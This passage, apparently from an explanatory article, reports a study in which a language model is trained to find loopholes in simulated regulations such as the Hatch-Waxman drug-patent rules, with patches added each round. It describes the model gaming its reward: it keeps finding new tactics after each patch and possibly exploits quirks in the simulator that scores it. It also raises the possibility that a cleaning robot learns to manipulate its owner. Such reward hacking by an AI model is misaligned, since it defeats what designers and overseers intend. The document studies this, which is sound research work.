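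| Regulation | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Patching made exploitation less rewarding. Scores levelled off early in most environments and later declined in four of the five. But new loopholes accumulated through all 100 rounds. Many later plans scored poorly and relied on the same underlying gap as earlier ones, with details that fitted the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches blocked a visible way of earning points but left the gap open.

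Basketball is an exception to the pattern, with only 12 loopholes in 100 rounds. It also had the lowest recall, so the model may have been poor at finding loopholes there, and the low count is not good evidence that the patches had closed them.

### The drug-patent environment

The drug-patent environment is based on the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 US law meant to bring cheaper generic medicines to market while protecting the companies that develop new ones. Schacht and Thomas (2004) explain in *The Hatch-Waxman Act* that a generic manufacturer could apply for approval before a patent expired by arguing that the patent was invalid or did not apply. If the patent holder sued within 45 days, the regulator had to withhold approval for 30 months unless a court settled the matter sooner.

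The delay was supposed to give the courts time to decide. In a 2002 study, the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, found that a company could list a new patent after the generic manufacturer had applied, sue again and get another 30 months of delay. It recommended allowing only one such delay per application, and Congress amended the law in 2003.

SocioHack restores the rules from before the amendment. The patent holder's tactic broke none of them, so a penalty for breaking the rules would not have affected it at any weight. The first patch in the training run limited companies to one delay, as the real amendment had. The model then turned to settlements that postpone competition, and the next patches restricted those. The FTC had raised a similar concern, finding that 14 of 20 settlements could have delayed other generic manufacturers. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled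 that payments to postpone a generic drug could be challenged under competition law.

Later patches dealt with new versions of old drugs and limited the number of lawsuits per drug. Congress had considered similar measures but had not passed them by 2026. The tactics differ in legal form, but the model earned points from all of them because they keep a competitor off the market for longer. After a patch blocked one tactic, the model could still earn points by finding another. Liu and colleagues describe the match with the historical order as a tendency, since nothing in the model's search for points requires it to follow a timeline.

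Even in this example, people disagreed about whether the law had a loophole that needed closing. Schacht and Thomas report that defenders of the original Act saw only isolated cases of misinterpretation and pointed out that 94% of generic applications had raised no patent issue. A designer who wants to penalise exploitation directly must first decide which legal tactics defeat the law's purpose.

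### Patches that open new loopholes

A patch can also create new loopholes. A reader's comment on the forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. Eurisko found that damaged warships could trade places with support ships at the rear, which the rules allowed but players had used only in desperation. The organisers made the exchange slower from 1982. According to Lenat, their changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

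The post gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so the robot breaks a blue one, and the owner adds another rule. The post suggests that the robot should treat these rules as examples and infer the broader rule against breaking vases. It leaves open whether this would work for less obvious rules, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead.

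*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends giving an agent a list of permitted strategies instead of a growing list of forbidden ones. Such a list resembles a complete action mask and is just as hard to write outside games. Liu and colleagues recommend patches that close the underlying gap, audits of a plan's consequences, and reviews by human experts. They also suggest that regulators could train a model on a draft law to find loopholes before the law takes effect.

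### How reliable the measurements are

Language models act as both the simulator and the judge, so their mistakes could affect the results. Liu and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 100 plan-amendment pairs. The first two annotators agreed on 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. The judge's label matched the final human label on 93. In three of its seven errors, the judge labeled a plan that obeyed the amendment as exploiting the loophole.

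The simulator was less reliable. Annotators checked how it had translated 64 plans into actions, and 90% of their individual verdicts were favorable. Among the plans for which it had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the translation only 74% of the time. Since the simulator calculates the points, some of these errors will have influenced training.

The model may also have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the regulations. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans and asked which the simulator would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, which they take as evidence that it was not merely exploiting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is fairly weak, because training can reinforce a quirk that earns points even if the model cannot predict which plan will score higher.

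The answer key is also incomplete. It contains only loopholes that regulators had noticed and closed, so finding a new one doesn't raise recall. Recall is a poor measure of harm, because a loophole that saves a traveller some money counts as much as one that keeps a cheaper medicine off the market for years.
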